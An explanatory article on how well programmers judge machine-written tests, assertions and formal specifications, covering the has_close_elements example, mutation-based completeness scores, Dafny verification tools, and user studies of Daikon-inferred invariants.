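# Can programmers correctly validate tests and formal specifications they did not write?

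## What it means to check a specification someone else wrote

A program specification is a checkable statement of what a program should do. Programmers have long written specifications, most often as tests. Large language models now write code faster than people can read it, so researchers have proposed that the model write both the code and a specification, a person confirm that the specification matches what they wanted, and a machine check the code against it. This approach depends on how well people judge specifications they did not write.

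### Tests, contracts and verifiers

A function is a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result. For example, `has_close_elements` takes a list of numbers and a threshold. It should return True if any two of the numbers are closer to each other than the threshold, and False otherwise. Writing it is the first problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises that OpenAI published to measure how well models write code.

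A test runs the function on one chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. For example, a test might check that the function returns False for the numbers 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 and a threshold of 0.5. The part of the test that decides whether the result is right is called the test oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) observe in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of research since 1978, that tools have become good at generating inputs but remain much worse at deciding what the program should do with them. Without a formal specification or assertion, a human tester has to make that decision.

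An assertion is a condition in the code that raises an error when it is false. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) describes a postcondition as an assertion that relates a function's inputs to its outputs and holds after any successful run. One postcondition therefore covers every input, while a test covers only one. A precondition must hold when the program calls the function, for example that the threshold is not negative. A function's preconditions and postconditions make up its contract.

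An invariant is a condition that holds at a given point in every run. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (Farchi, 2026) gives an example from online banking, where the sum of all account balances is the same before and after every transfer.

A program can evaluate assertions while it runs, but this checks only those runs. A verifier is a tool that tries to prove that the code meets its specification on every input the precondition allows. *claimcheck* (2026) points out that the verifier can check the code only against the specification, so the proof is only as good as the specification.

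Farchi's case study shows that a proof can succeed even when the specification is missing a necessary condition. A language model wrote the contract for a money transfer in Z, a notation based on set theory. The contract named a paying user and a paying account but didn't require the user to own the account, so it allowed transfers out of a stranger's account. The proof that money is conserved still succeeded, because moving a stranger's money leaves the total unchanged. Farchi noticed the gap when reading the contract and restored the ownership condition. Since this is one example, found by the person who designed the method, it shows that review can find such a gap but not how often it does.

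### Rejecting what was intended, accepting what was not

A specification is correct if it never rejects behaviour that the user intended, and over-restrictive if it sometimes does. It is complete if it rejects all behaviour that the user did not intend, and weak if it allows some of it. The weakest kind is a vacuous specification, which every program satisfies. Endres and colleagues give the example of the postcondition `true`, which is correct because it never raises an error, but useless.

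The literature has no settled names for these properties. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls a specification sound when it does not reject valid implementations and complete when it rejects incorrect ones. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound when everything it accepts is right, and complete when it accepts everything that is right. Each paper's "sound" is therefore close to the other's "complete".

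Both errors can sit in one line of code. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, a paper they wrote with Yuriy Brun and Madeline Endres, open with a developer who asks a model for an oracle for `has_close_elements` and receives an assertion equivalent to this one:

```
assert not result or any(a != b and abs(a - b) < threshold
    for a in numbers for b in numbers)
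```

Here `result` is what the function returned, `abs(a - b)` is the distance between two numbers, and `!=` means "is not equal to". In English, this means that either the function returned False or two unequal numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold. At first reading, that seems to match the description of the function.

For the list [1.0, 1.0] and a threshold of 0.5, the right answer is True because the two numbers are at distance zero. OpenAI's reference solution returns True because it compares numbers at different positions in the list. The assertion instead compares numbers with different values, so it finds no pair to compare, its second half is false, and it raises an error even though the answer is right. This happens only when the list's sole close pair is a repeated number, so a reader who tries a few ordinary lists will not notice the problem. The tests for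 this problem do include repeated numbers, though. *StackSight* (2024) reproduces the C++ version, which has a test that expects true for a list with 2.0 in it twice and every other gap at least 1.0.

The second error is in `not result or`, which makes the assertion pass whenever the function returns False, even if that answer is wrong. A function that always returns False would pass for every list and threshold.

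Fixing either of the two errors leaves the other in place. The table applies four conditions to the list [1.0, 1.0] with threshold 0.5. A "close pair" means two numbers at different positions in the list that differ by less than the threshold.

| Condition | Right result (True) | Wrong result (False) | Kind of specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is True exactly when a close pair exists | accepts | rejects | correct and complete |
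| If the result is True, a close pair exists | accepts | accepts | correct but weak |
| The result is True exactly when a close pair exists, and the list has more than two numbers | rejects | rejects | complete but over-restrictive |
| The model's assertion | rejects | accepts | over-restrictive and weak |

On this input the model's assertion is exactly backwards. On most inputs it behaves like the assertion in the second row. Fixing only the comparison of values would produce that second assertion, which still ignores every False.

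A single test can be over-restrictive too. *AgentCoder* (2023) reproduces tests that a model wrote for the same function, and one of them expects True for the list [1.0, 2.5, 3.5, 5.0] with threshold 1.0. The smallest gap in that list is exactly 1.0, which is not below the threshold, so the right answer is False and the test would reject a correct program. Another expects True for three copies of 3.0 with a threshold of zero, but no distance is below zero. A test with the right expected value is correct but extremely weak, because it constrains the program on only one input. Researchers mostly measure a specification's strength by counting how many deliberately broken programs it catches.

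### The code, the description and the intent

To judge whether a specification is right, a reviewer has to compare it with something, which may be the code, a written description of what the code should do, or what they themselves want.

Comparing a specification with the code is the easiest check to set up and the least informative about intent. If the code has a bug, a specification that matches it has the same bug, so a match doesn't show that the specification is what the programmer intended. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) explains that it does not extract specifications from an implementation because doing so would tie the check to possibly faulty code.

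A written description is independent of the code, but it is often ambiguous. Endres and colleagues give the example of a function that removes duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the programmer wants [1, 3, 4], with the repeated number removed entirely, while many readers of the description would expect [1, 2, 3, 4]. GPT-4 produced two postconditions for this function. One requires the result to have as many distinct values as the input, so it rejects [1, 3, 4]. The other requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input, so it accepts [1, 3, 4]. Both are defensible readings of the description, and only someone who knows the intent can choose between them.

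Endres and colleagues treat the second postcondition as the one that matches. It is correct but weak, because the empty list satisfies it for any input. Lahiri's version of the example rules out the empty list by also requiring that every number that occurs once in the input appear in the result. Together, the two conditions still accept the reordered list [4, 3, 1]. That is a flaw only if the user cares about order, which the request "remove duplicates" doesn't specify. The user may not have thought about order until they see such a list.

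*From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) summarises how software engineers use two terms: validation means checking whether a product fits the actual needs of its intended users, and verification means checking whether it fits its specification. Confirming that a specification matches one's own intent is validation in this sense.

Most experiments measure one of the other two comparisons. Kaufman and Murali showed participants a function, its description and a postcondition, told them to assume that the code was right, and asked whether the postcondition described the function's behaviour. The study in *SpecSyn* (2026) gave 17 people 70 pairs of code and specification to rate. Experimenters use these comparisons because they need a known correct answer to score responses against, and they can't see what a participant intends. If they write the intent down,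 the participant is comparing the specification with a text. The results are therefore indirect evidence about the proposal. Programmers checking a specification against their own intent might do better than participants working from a two-line description if they know exactly what they want, or worse if they have only a vague idea.

### The proposal to confirm intent through specifications

Endres and colleagues describe a check in which the programmer who wrote an ambiguous description reads the candidate postconditions and confirms the one that matches what they meant. They also mention a workflow in which the user first accepts a few specifications, which then constrain the code the model suggests.

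Lahiri, who is also an author of that paper, made the general case in March 2026. He uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. The gap is as old as programming, but he argues that language models widen it because they produce code faster than anyone can examine it, and the code looks right whether or not it is. Developers who accept such code with little or no reading lose the safeguard of review. He argues that formal specifications are then the only check that can keep up with the amount of code, and that they have become practical because the same models can write them and the tools that test or prove code against them are mature. When nobody reads the code, the specification becomes the "primary interface" between the person and the program.

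Checking a specification is attractive because it can stay short while the code grows. In Farchi's case study, the generated program grew from 106 lines to 265 when he added scheduled transfers, and the conservation invariant did not change. But it stayed the same because it has nothing to do with scheduling, and a program that ignored every transfer request would also satisfy it. Conditions strong enough to exclude such programs tend to grow with the function. For `has_close_elements`, the complete condition in the table's first row repeats nearly all of the function's logic. Reviewing a specification saves the most reading when a result is hard to compute but easy to check. In other cases, the reviewer may be reading the program again in a denser notation.

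*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) objects that a model-written specification "only relocates the trust problem" from the code to the specification. Lahiri concedes most of this. He writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", calls validation the central bottleneck, and asks for automatic measures of specification quality and for short, well-chosen questions to the user. His case depends on users answering those questions correctly, though not on their being good at reading contracts unaided.

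Kaufman and Murali write that the key assumption behind all these proposals is that developers can accurately evaluate what the machine has written. They call this assumption largely unexamined, and in their own experiment programmers recognised only 49% of the incorrect assertions as incorrect. The assumption is even more demanding for people who do not program, since, as *FlowCheck* (2026) observes, they cannot easily inspect formal abstractions. Reviewers also have to do more than read the notation. In the assertion above, they have to notice that one comparison is wrong and that a whole case is missing, as Farchi's ownership condition was.

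A reviewer can approve a flawed specification, which is a false acceptance, or reject a correct one, which is a false rejection. These mistakes are separate from the errors that arise when a specification is used to check a program. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes two such errors for oracles. In a miss, the program does something wrong and passes, and in a false alarm, it behaves properly and fails.

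A reviewer who approves the condition in the table's second row is right if asked whether it is correct, but makes a false acceptance if asked whether it captures everything the function should do. Kaufman and Murali asked for the two judgements separately.

The harm from a false acceptance depends on the flaw in the specification. If the specification is too weak, wrong code passes and the programmer becomes more confident in it. If it is too strict, it rejects correct code, and a programmer or model that trusts it will change the code until it passes. For example, `has_close_elements` would start returning False for [1.0, 1.0]. A false rejection wastes the time needed to write or request another specification, and sometimes discards a useful check. A reviewer with an acceptance bias tends to call specifications correct whether or not they are. Such a reviewer will make few false rejections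 and many false acceptances, and will appear highly accurate in any study that shows them only correct specifications.

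## Measuring weak, vacuous and over-restrictive specifications without a human judge

Experimenters score people against known answers, which usually come from automatic measures, many of them built to grade language models. Each measure detects some flaws and misses others, so the choice of measure affects which specifications count as flawed.

### Correctness and completeness scores

Endres and colleagues grade a postcondition with two scores. Both require a set of test inputs and a reference program that the experimenter assumes is correct.

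A postcondition counts as correct if it is true for every test input and the output the reference program gives for that input. If it is false even once, it has rejected a right answer, so it is over-restrictive.

To measure completeness, they use mutants, which are faulty versions of the program. A postcondition rejects a mutant if it is false for the mutant's output on at least one test input. The score is the share of mutants it rejects:

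completeness = mutants rejected / all mutants

For example, suppose an experimenter tests `has_close_elements` on four lists, each with a threshold of 0.5. The right answer is False for [1.0, 2.0, 3.0] and True for [1.0, 2.8, 3.0], [1.0, 1.0] and [5.0, 1.0, 5.2]. The weak postcondition from before requires that a close pair exist whenever the result is True. It holds for all four right answers, so it is correct. The table shows its results against four mutants.

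| Mutant | Lists it gets wrong | Does the postcondition reject it? |
|---|---|---|
| Always returns False | [1.0, 2.8, 3.0], [1.0, 1.0], [5.0, 1.0, 5.2] | no |
| Always returns True | [1.0, 2.0, 3.0] | yes |
| Compares only neighbouring numbers | [5.0, 1.0, 5.2] | no |
| Looks for numbers further apart than the threshold | [1.0, 2.0, 3.0], [1.0, 1.0] | yes |

The postcondition rejects two of the four mutants, so its completeness is 0.5. It can only catch programs that wrongly return True, so it would have scored 1.0 if the experimenter had used only the two mutants that do this. The correctness check also depends on the choice of inputs. The model-written assertion that compares values instead of positions fails on [1.0, 1.0], but it would pass if that list were not among the inputs.

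Endres and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the mutants. For each problem, they collected 200 attempted solutions and kept those that failed a test, then asked for 200 more with a deliberate error. They kept one mutant for each distinct set of failed tests, which left a median of 55 per problem. They argue that the usual method, changing one operator at a time, produces mutants that are too close to the reference program and misses mistakes that people make when they structure the code differently. The source of the mutants also affects the score. GPT-4's more ambitious postconditions rejected 85% of all mutants on average, compared with 81% of those GPT-3.5 had produced by accident.

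The models in this 2023 study are now several generations old, but their scores show a trade-off between correctness and completeness. When GPT-4 was prompted to capture the whole function, 63% of its postconditions were correct, and the correct ones had an average completeness of 0.85. When it was prompted to capture only one aspect, 77% were correct, but average completeness fell to 0.52. Under the same two prompts, GPT-3.5 was correct 46% and 55% of the time, and the open model StarChat was correct 21% and 25% of the time.

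Many of the correct postconditions constrained very little. Endres and colleagues sorted 900 of GPT-4's postconditions by hand and found that almost half included a check of the result's type, for example that it is an integer. Postconditions with a type check rejected only 27% of mutants on average, while those that set part of the result equal to a formula rejected 89%.

### Testing a specification with a verifier

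These scores require a program to evaluate the postcondition. Specifications written for verifiers often contain conditions that a program cannot evaluate, such as a statement about all integers. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, tests such specifications with the verifier. He uses Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer writes a contract for each method (Dafny's term for a function that performs steps) and a built-in verifier checks the method's body against the contract.

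One measure of a specification's quality needs only tests, each with an input and its expected output. For each test, a tool replaces the method's body with code that returns the expected output, then uses a verifier to check whether the postcondition provably holds. The specification counts as correct if the proof succeeds for every test. The tool then changes each expected output in up to five ways, for example by dropping an element from a list or adding a random number to an integer. Completeness is the share of these changed outputs for which the proof fails.

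One of his examples is a method that finds the elements two arrays share. GPT-4 wrote a specification that requires every element of the result to be in both arrays and forbids repeats. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the expected result is [4, 5]. The verifier rejects [6], but it accepts [4] alone or [5] alone, because the specification doesn't require the result to contain all the shared elements. The specification scores 0.6, although the benchmark's creators had labelled it strong.

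Scores from the two methods are not comparable, even for the same postcondition. The output of `has_close_elements` is True or False, so the only way to change a correct output is to flip it. On the four lists above, the weak postcondition rejects the flipped output only for [1.0, 2.0, 3.0]. Its completeness is therefore 0.25 by this method, compared with 0.5 by the method of Endres and colleagues.

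Testing with a verifier can find both over-restrictive and weak specifications, but only for behavior the tests cover. A verifier also sometimes fails to prove a true statement. To confirm that 97 is prime, for example, it has to consider every possible divisor up to 96, and it may not do this without help. Such a failure could make a correct specification look over-restrictive. Lahiri argues that failures on changed outputs are more reliable, since the verifier has already proved almost the same statement for the right output. When he wrote the paper, he had successfully applied the tool to 64 of 153 specifications, and its scores agreed with human labels for most of those 64.

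Both correctness checks are pass-or-fail, so a specification that fails one test out of hundreds gets the same result as one that fails them all. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) instead reports the share of correct outputs that a postcondition rejects and the share of wrong outputs that it accepts.

### Changing the program under a fixed contract

Mutation testing began as a way to evaluate test suites. A tool makes a small change to a program and reruns the tests. If they all still pass, the suite may have a gap. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applies the same idea to contracts. The tool takes a Dafny program that verifies, changes its code but not its contract, and runs the verifier again. If the changed program still verifies, the contract allows both versions and may be too weak.

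Their example is again the method that finds the elements two arrays share. If the block that adds elements to the result is removed, the method always returns an empty list but still verifies against its contract. The contract becomes strong enough if it requires the result to contain an element exactly when both arrays do.

The tool makes 40 kinds of change, some taken from mutation tools for other languages and some based on bug fixes in public Dafny projects. Amaral and colleagues ran it on 794 programs and generated 118,458 mutants. They then read 284 of the mutants that still verified and identified five weak specifications in real projects. Someone has to read the surviving mutants because some are equivalent to the original, meaning that the code looks different but always gives the same result, so they would survive even a perfect contract.

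Conversely, a weak contract can seem stronger than it is. To verify a loop, Dafny needs an invariant and a proof that the loop ends, and a mutation can break either. The verifier then rejects the mutant even if the contract allows its result.

This method cannot find over-restrictive postconditions. A postcondition that forbids some intended behaviour rejects more mutants than a correct one, so it looks better. The method also cannot find a bug that the program and the contract share.

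A tool can also change the specification and keep the program. IronSpec, a tool described by Amaral and colleagues, makes a specification stricter and checks whether the original program still verifies. If it does, the program guarantees more than its specification requires, and the developer can decide whether to add the extra condition. IronSpec found two specification faults in 14 Dafny methods this way. The user doesn't always want the extra guarantee. For example, a program that happens to return a sorted list would also satisfy a stricter specification that requires sorting, even if the user doesn't care about the order.

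### Vacuity and proof coverage

A specification can also pass because its condition never applies. This problem is familiar from model checking, which explores all possible states of a system model to see whether a property holds. The property "every request eventually gets a reply" is true of a model in which nobody ever makes a request. A vacuity check detects this by changing part of the property, for example replacing "gets a reply" with something impossible. If the property still holds, that part made no difference. Coverage checks instead keep the property and look for parts of the system that could change without affecting the outcome.

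*ProofPulse* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026) applies these ideas to Dafny, extending work by Tomb and Joshi that built on the link between vacuity and coverage. Dafny's verifier turns the program and its contract into logical formulas and passes them to a solver. When a proof succeeds, the solver can list the facts it used. If a line of code or a condition is missing from the list, someone could change it without breaking the proof. The ProofPulse tool marks each program element as needed for a postcondition, needed only for side checks such as whether an index is in range, or not needed at all.

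ProofPulse is good at finding vacuous proofs because it shows which parts of the code and specification a proof uses. In one example, a method has a precondition that no input can satisfy and a postcondition that 2 equals 3. The verifier accepts the method because the postcondition has to hold only for inputs that meet the precondition, and there are none. ProofPulse marks the whole body as unneeded and shows that the proof uses only the precondition. A simpler test, called smoke testing, inserts the assertion `false` into the code. If the verifier can prove it, the assumptions at that point contradict each other.

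Proof coverage is much worse at finding ordinary weakness. Silva and colleagues compared ProofPulse's verdicts with human labels for model-written Dafny programs. In its best configuration, the tool classified 218 sets of postconditions. It rated 13 as weak, and the human labels agreed on all of them. It rated the other 205 as strong, but people had labelled 21 of those weak, so it found only 13 of the 34 weak cases. The paper reports a precision of 0.90 for the verdict "strong", but rating every set strong would have scored 0.84. A warning from ProofPulse is therefore informative, but the absence of one adds little evidence that the postconditions are strong.

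ProofPulse misses weak postconditions because it measures whether the proof uses the code, and the proof of a weak postcondition can use all of it. For example, every line of a function that computes the volume of a cylinder can contribute to a proof that the volume is not negative, but that postcondition barely constrains the volume. ProofPulse also always reports conditions about all elements of a list as unneeded, even when the proof uses them, because Dafny's output doesn't record how the solver uses such conditions.

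ProofPulse does better on preconditions. It flagged the preconditions of 104 programs as unnecessary, and people had labelled them optional in 98 of those programs. An unnecessary precondition may be over-restrictive because it excludes inputs the program can handle, but a developer may have excluded them on purpose.

### Certificates and property-based testing

Mutation and proof coverage give hints that a person has to interpret. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) instead produces evidence that anyone can recheck with Dafny. The paper calls a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every input that meets the precondition, and weak if it allows two or more outputs for at least one such input.

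To show that a specification is strong, their tool generates a new method that calls the original twice on equal inputs and asserts that the two results are equal. Dafny checks a call using only the called method's contract, not its body, so the proof succeeds only if the contract alone determines the result.

To show that a specification is weak, DafnyCert searches for a second program that meets the same contract and an input on which the two programs differ. It uses MutDafny to find the second program, a mutant of the original, and property-based testing to find the input. In property-based testing, a programmer states a condition that should always hold, and a tool generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. DafnyCert uses Hypothesis, a Python library for this technique, to generate inputs that meet the precondition, then compares the outputs of the two programs. If the outputs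 differ, the mutant is not equivalent to the original. This check removes the false alarms that MutDafny produces on its own.

One of the paper's examples is a method that computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too large. Its postcondition requires only that the answer is not negative. The tool replaced the method's body with a line that returns 0, and the method still verified. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the mutant returns 0.

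Property-based testing can also be used without mutants, by running the reference program on generated inputs and checking its outputs against the postcondition. Any failure means that the postcondition is over-restrictive or the program is wrong. This method cannot reveal weakness, since a correct program satisfies a weak postcondition on every input. It can also miss an over-restrictive postcondition that fails only on unusual inputs. For example, a generator that fills lists with random decimals would almost never repeat a number, so it would be unlikely to find the error on [1.0, 1.0].

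Silva and colleagues certified 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks, 3,570 of them automatically. They found 3,323 specifications (85%) to be weak, including hundreds labelled strong in the benchmarks.

This definition of strength does not refer to what the user wants, and sometimes several answers are right. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, give an example in a study of Dafny specifications written by models. A method should return a position at which a value occurs in an array, or −1 if it doesn't occur. In different attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote three versions of the postcondition, which combine these four conditions:

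1. If the result is −1, the value is not in the array.
2. If the result is zero or more, it is a valid position that holds the value.
3. The result is at least −1 and less than the length of the array.
4. If the result is zero or more, no earlier position holds the value.

The table shows which results each version allows for the value 3 in the array [3, 2, 1, 3], where positions count from zero. Its last column applies DafnyCert's definition to the example.

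| Conditions | Results allowed | Compared with the description | By DafnyCert's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0, 3 and any number below −1 | weak | weak |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 and 3 | correct and complete | weak |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0 | over-restrictive | strong |

The method scans the array from the start, so it satisfies all three versions of the contract and the verifier accepts each one. Faria and colleagues tell the versions apart with tests that the verifier checks using only the contract. Dafny cannot prove from conditions 1 and 2 alone that searching for 2 returns position 1, so that test exposes the weak version. To expose the over-restrictive version, they add a statement that the verifier should fail to prove, that searching for 3 returns position 0. If the verifier proves it, the contract has ruled out a legitimate answer.

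### How often model-written specifications are flawed

In *VeriAct*, Misu, Ma and Lopes (2026) measured how many specifications pass a verifier but are still wrong or weak. They had six models write contracts for Java methods under 11 prompt configurations, and checked the contracts with the OpenJML verifier. They scored the postconditions of accepted contracts much as Lahiri did, by testing them against correct and changed outputs, and scored the preconditions by whether they admit valid inputs and exclude invalid ones.

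One accepted contract was for a method that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters and returns other characters unchanged. Its precondition was over-restrictive because it excluded digits, which the method handles correctly. Its postcondition was weak because it allowed a lower-case letter to become any upper-case letter and placed no condition on the results for other characters.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model tested, had the best results. Misu and colleagues call a contract "meaningfully verified" if it passes the verifier and scores at least 0.50 on both correctness and completeness of the postcondition. On the easier of two benchmarks, with 120 methods, up to 67% of the model's contracts passed the verifier and up to 50% were meaningfully verified. On the harder benchmark, with 662 methods, the best prompting method got 36% of contracts past the verifier, but no model had more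 than 11% meaningfully verified.

A successful proof can mean little. Houdini, an older tool that does not use a language model, starts with many conditions from fixed templates and deletes those the verifier refutes until the rest pass. Its contracts passed for 87% of the methods in the easier benchmark, but only 2% were meaningfully verified.

The threshold of 0.50 is lenient, because a postcondition can reach it while rejecting half of the correct outputs. But the low rates may partly reflect the verifier's limits, since a correct condition that OpenJML cannot prove for an example counts as a failure. Misu and colleagues built an agent that revises its contracts using these scores, and it raised the meaningful rate by 5 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 12 on the harder one. Some of this gain is expected, because the agent stops when it reaches the target on the same measure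 used to grade it.

Faria and colleagues got much better results. They took 110 small Dafny programs, removed all contracts and proof steps, and asked models to write them again. A combination of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 produced a version that verified for 98% of the programs within eight attempts. The researchers compared the preconditions and postconditions with expert solutions by hand and found 106 of 110 logically equivalent. Of the other four, one had an over-restrictive postcondition and three had preconditions that allowed inputs the description excluded.

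The two studies differ in ways that could explain the gap. Faria and colleagues gave the models descriptions and tests, along with the verifier's error messages after each failed attempt. Because the verifier also checked the tests, weak contracts usually failed and the model had to try again. Misu and colleagues removed the names of classes and methods so that the models had to work from the code. Their models were also mostly older. The results suggest that current models write good specifications for short programs when they have good tests, and that without such tests, passing a verifier is weak evidence of quality.

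The study by Prasetya and colleagues lies between these two. They gave 24 models descriptions of 40 functions and asked for complete postconditions, with ten attempts each. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote postconditions that accepted no wrong outputs for the typical function, but accepted more than a quarter of them for some functions. No model correctly specified the function that finds the string with the longest run of one repeated letter. Two came close but also counted repeated digits.

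### Where the right answers come from

All these measures depend on something a person has already accepted as correct. Endres and colleagues treat the reference program and the tests as ground truth for what the user intends, so a bug in the reference program can make a correct postcondition fail the correctness check.

Lahiri's method uses expected outputs instead of a reference program, but these outputs can also be wrong. He found that several specifications people had labelled strong failed his correctness check because the benchmark's builders had copied expected values into the tests incorrectly. One test listed the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, so the check rejected a correct specification.

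More often, the tests are right but too few. Endres and colleagues used an extended test set averaging 775 tests per problem. They estimate that about 1% of the 900 postconditions they checked by hand were wrong but passed these tests. With the smaller original HumanEval tests, 7% of GPT-4's apparent successes would have been false. Prasetya and colleagues wrote tests that exercised every branch of each program and then added automatically generated ones. The added tests exposed faults in 32 of Claude 3.7's postconditions, or 9.6% of those that had passed the handwritten tests.

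MutDafny, ProofPulse and DafnyCert need no expected outputs, but they start from a program that already verifies. They can show how tightly a contract constrains that program, or whether the proof depends on it, but not whether the program does what the user wanted.

These gaps also affect experiments with people. Suppose a participant rejects the model's assertion for `has_close_elements` because it fails on [1.0, 1.0], but the experimenter's tests contain no list with a repeated number. The experimenter would then count the assertion as correct and the participant's answer as a false rejection.

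## Experiments on invariants inferred from program runs

Researchers studied how people sort machine-written specifications long before language models could write them. The specifications came from Daikon, a tool that runs a program, records the values of its variables and reports conditions that held every time. Some held only by accident, so a person has to find and remove them.

### How Daikon infers an invariant

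Nimmer and Ernst describe the procedure in *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications* (2002). Daikon adds code to the program that records the values of variables whenever a function starts or ends, and the user runs the program on a set of tests. Daikon has a fixed list of templates, such as "x equals a constant", "x is at most y" and "x is an element of the list y", which it fills with combinations of up to three variables. It checks these candidates against the recorded values and discards a candidate as soon as one value contradicts it. It then estimates the probability that each remaining candidate would hold by chance, and reports the candidate only if that probability is below a limit the user can set.

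Daikon reports the surviving conditions as preconditions and postconditions. For a class, which groups data with the methods that work on it, Daikon also reports conditions that the data always meets between method calls.

A condition can hold in every test but be false in general. If every test calls `has_close_elements` with a threshold of 0.5, Daikon can report that the threshold is always 0.5. *Are My Invariants Valid?* (Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues, 2019) describes a real case from a C# library, involving a method that adds a number to a counter. The tests called the method only once on each counter, so Daikon inferred that the counter is always zero before the call and always equal to the added number afterwards. Both conditions are over-restrictive, because a second call on the same counter can violate them.

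More varied tests remove many of the invariants that hold only by accident, but they don't help when the program itself is wrong, because a bug that shows up in every run becomes part of the inferred specification.

### Sorting invariants with a checker at hand

Nimmer and Ernst, in *Invariant Inference for Static Checking* (2002), tested whether Daikon's mistakes hinder its users. Participants worked with ESC/Java, which examines a Java program without running it and warns about possible crashes, such as reading past the end of an array. ESC/Java checks each method separately and uses annotations, which are conditions written into the code, to determine what the other methods guarantee. It also warns about any annotation it cannot verify.

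The 41 participants had been programming for 12 years on average, and most were graduate students at MIT or the University of Washington. None had used ESC/Java before. Each worked on two of three short textbook classes and had up to an hour per class to write annotations until ESC/Java gave no more warnings. Some participants started with almost no annotations. Others had help from Houdini, the template-based tool that Misu and colleagues later tested, which ran in the background. The rest received a class that already contained Daikon's output and had to delete the false conditions and add the missing ones.

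The researchers varied the quality of Daikon's output by giving it three sets of tests. One of the classes, StackAr, is a stack, a collection in which the last item added is the first removed. When the tests made 32 calls to StackAr, 54% of the conditions that Daikon proposed were correct. This rose to 83% with 141 calls and 100% with 2,783 calls. For QueueAr, the hardest class, the corresponding figures were 37%, 47% and 74%.

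Nimmer and Ernst scored each participant by making the fewest edits to the final annotations that would satisfy ESC/Java, then calculating what share of the participant's annotations survived. The average was 98% on StackAr and the third class, DisjSets, and 88% on QueueAr, which nobody completed. These shares did not differ significantly between participants who started from Daikon's output and those who did not, and Daikon's false conditions did not measurably slow anyone down. Excluding QueueAr, participants completed 71% of the tasks with either tool and 36% without one.

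In interviews after the experiment, reported in Nimmer's *Automatic Generation and Checking of Program Specifications* (2002), most participants said it was easy to remove incorrect annotations, because ESC/Java's warnings quickly led them to conditions that did not hold. Some said that a few complex conditions took a while to evaluate. Warnings about true annotations were harder to resolve, because participants had to work out what else ESC/Java needed to prove them. Nimmer concludes that users "effortlessly discard poor suggestions".

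One of Daikon's false conditions did mislead some participants. DisjSets stores groups of numbered elements by linking each element to a parent. In the smaller sets of tests, every parent happened to have a lower number than its child, so Daikon reported this as a condition. The textbook diagrams given to participants showed the same pattern, and some participants believed the condition and spent time trying to prove it. The checker could fail to verify the condition, but participants still had to decide whether it was false or the proof was incomplete.

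The results may also understate the harm from poor suggestions. Excluding the QueueAr tasks, the completion rate was 54% when Daikon's output came from the smallest tests and 100% when it came from the best tests. Nimmer and Ernst found no statistically significant difference between these rates, but the groups were small. Daikon's output from the smallest tests also omitted more of the conditions that participants needed, so false conditions may not explain the lower completion rate.

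### Sorting invariants on paper

In *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), Staats, Hong and colleagues measured how well people judge invariants without the checker used in the earlier study. They describe that study as having 33 participants, the number in a draft by Nimmer and Ernst, and note that it did not rigorously measure how well people classify invariants.

They ran two studies in South Korea. The first had 11 graduate students at KAIST, and the second had 20 undergraduates at Kyungpook National University (KNU), one of whom dropped out. Each of the remaining 30 participants received one of three Java classes: StackAr again, Matrix, or PolyFunction, which represents polynomials. StackAr has 35 statements, and the other two have between 110 and 150.

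The researchers produced the invariants by running Daikon on 1,000 random test inputs per class. Daikon wrote them in JML, a notation for Java specifications that mostly uses Java syntax. The researchers deleted all preconditions, because a precondition expresses how the author meant the method to be used, which a tester cannot know from the code. They had considered telling participants to assume the preconditions were right, but several were obviously false and confused people in trial runs.

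The researchers also had to establish which of the remaining invariants were correct. They tried about ten tools that might have proved this, but none worked. They then tried to break each invariant with 100,000 new random inputs, and with a second random tester they wrote for each class and ran for 24 hours. Three of them examined the surviving invariants by hand, looking for inputs that would violate them. They labeled every invariant they could not break "correct", so a few of those labels may be wrong. The "incorrect" labels are certain because an input violated each of those invariants.

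Participants attended a lecture on invariants, then wrote five of their own to get to know the class's code. They then marked each of Daikon's invariants as correct or incorrect, or left it blank. They worked on paper and had 60 minutes at KAIST and 35 at KNU. The researchers presented the task as preparation for regression testing, which checks that a new version of a program still behaves like the old one. Participants could therefore assume that the code was correct and judge only whether each invariant always held for it.

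The table shows the average share of invariants that participants classified correctly. The last column is the average of the two before it, weighted by the number of invariants of each kind.

| Study and class | Invariants | Share that were correct | Correct ones recognised | Incorrect ones recognised | All recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, StackAr | 85 | 64.7% | 90.9% | 55.5% | 78% |
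| KAIST, Matrix | 127 | 81.9% | 75.9% | 73.9% | 76% |
| KAIST, PolyFunction | 124 | 79.0% | 71.4% | 46.1% | 66% |
| KNU, StackAr | 85 | 64.7% | 74.5% | 41.4% | 63% |
| KNU, Matrix | 88 | 79.5% | 69.0% | 60.1% | 67% |
| KNU, PolyFunction | 84 | 83.3% | 68.3% | 54.7% | 66% |

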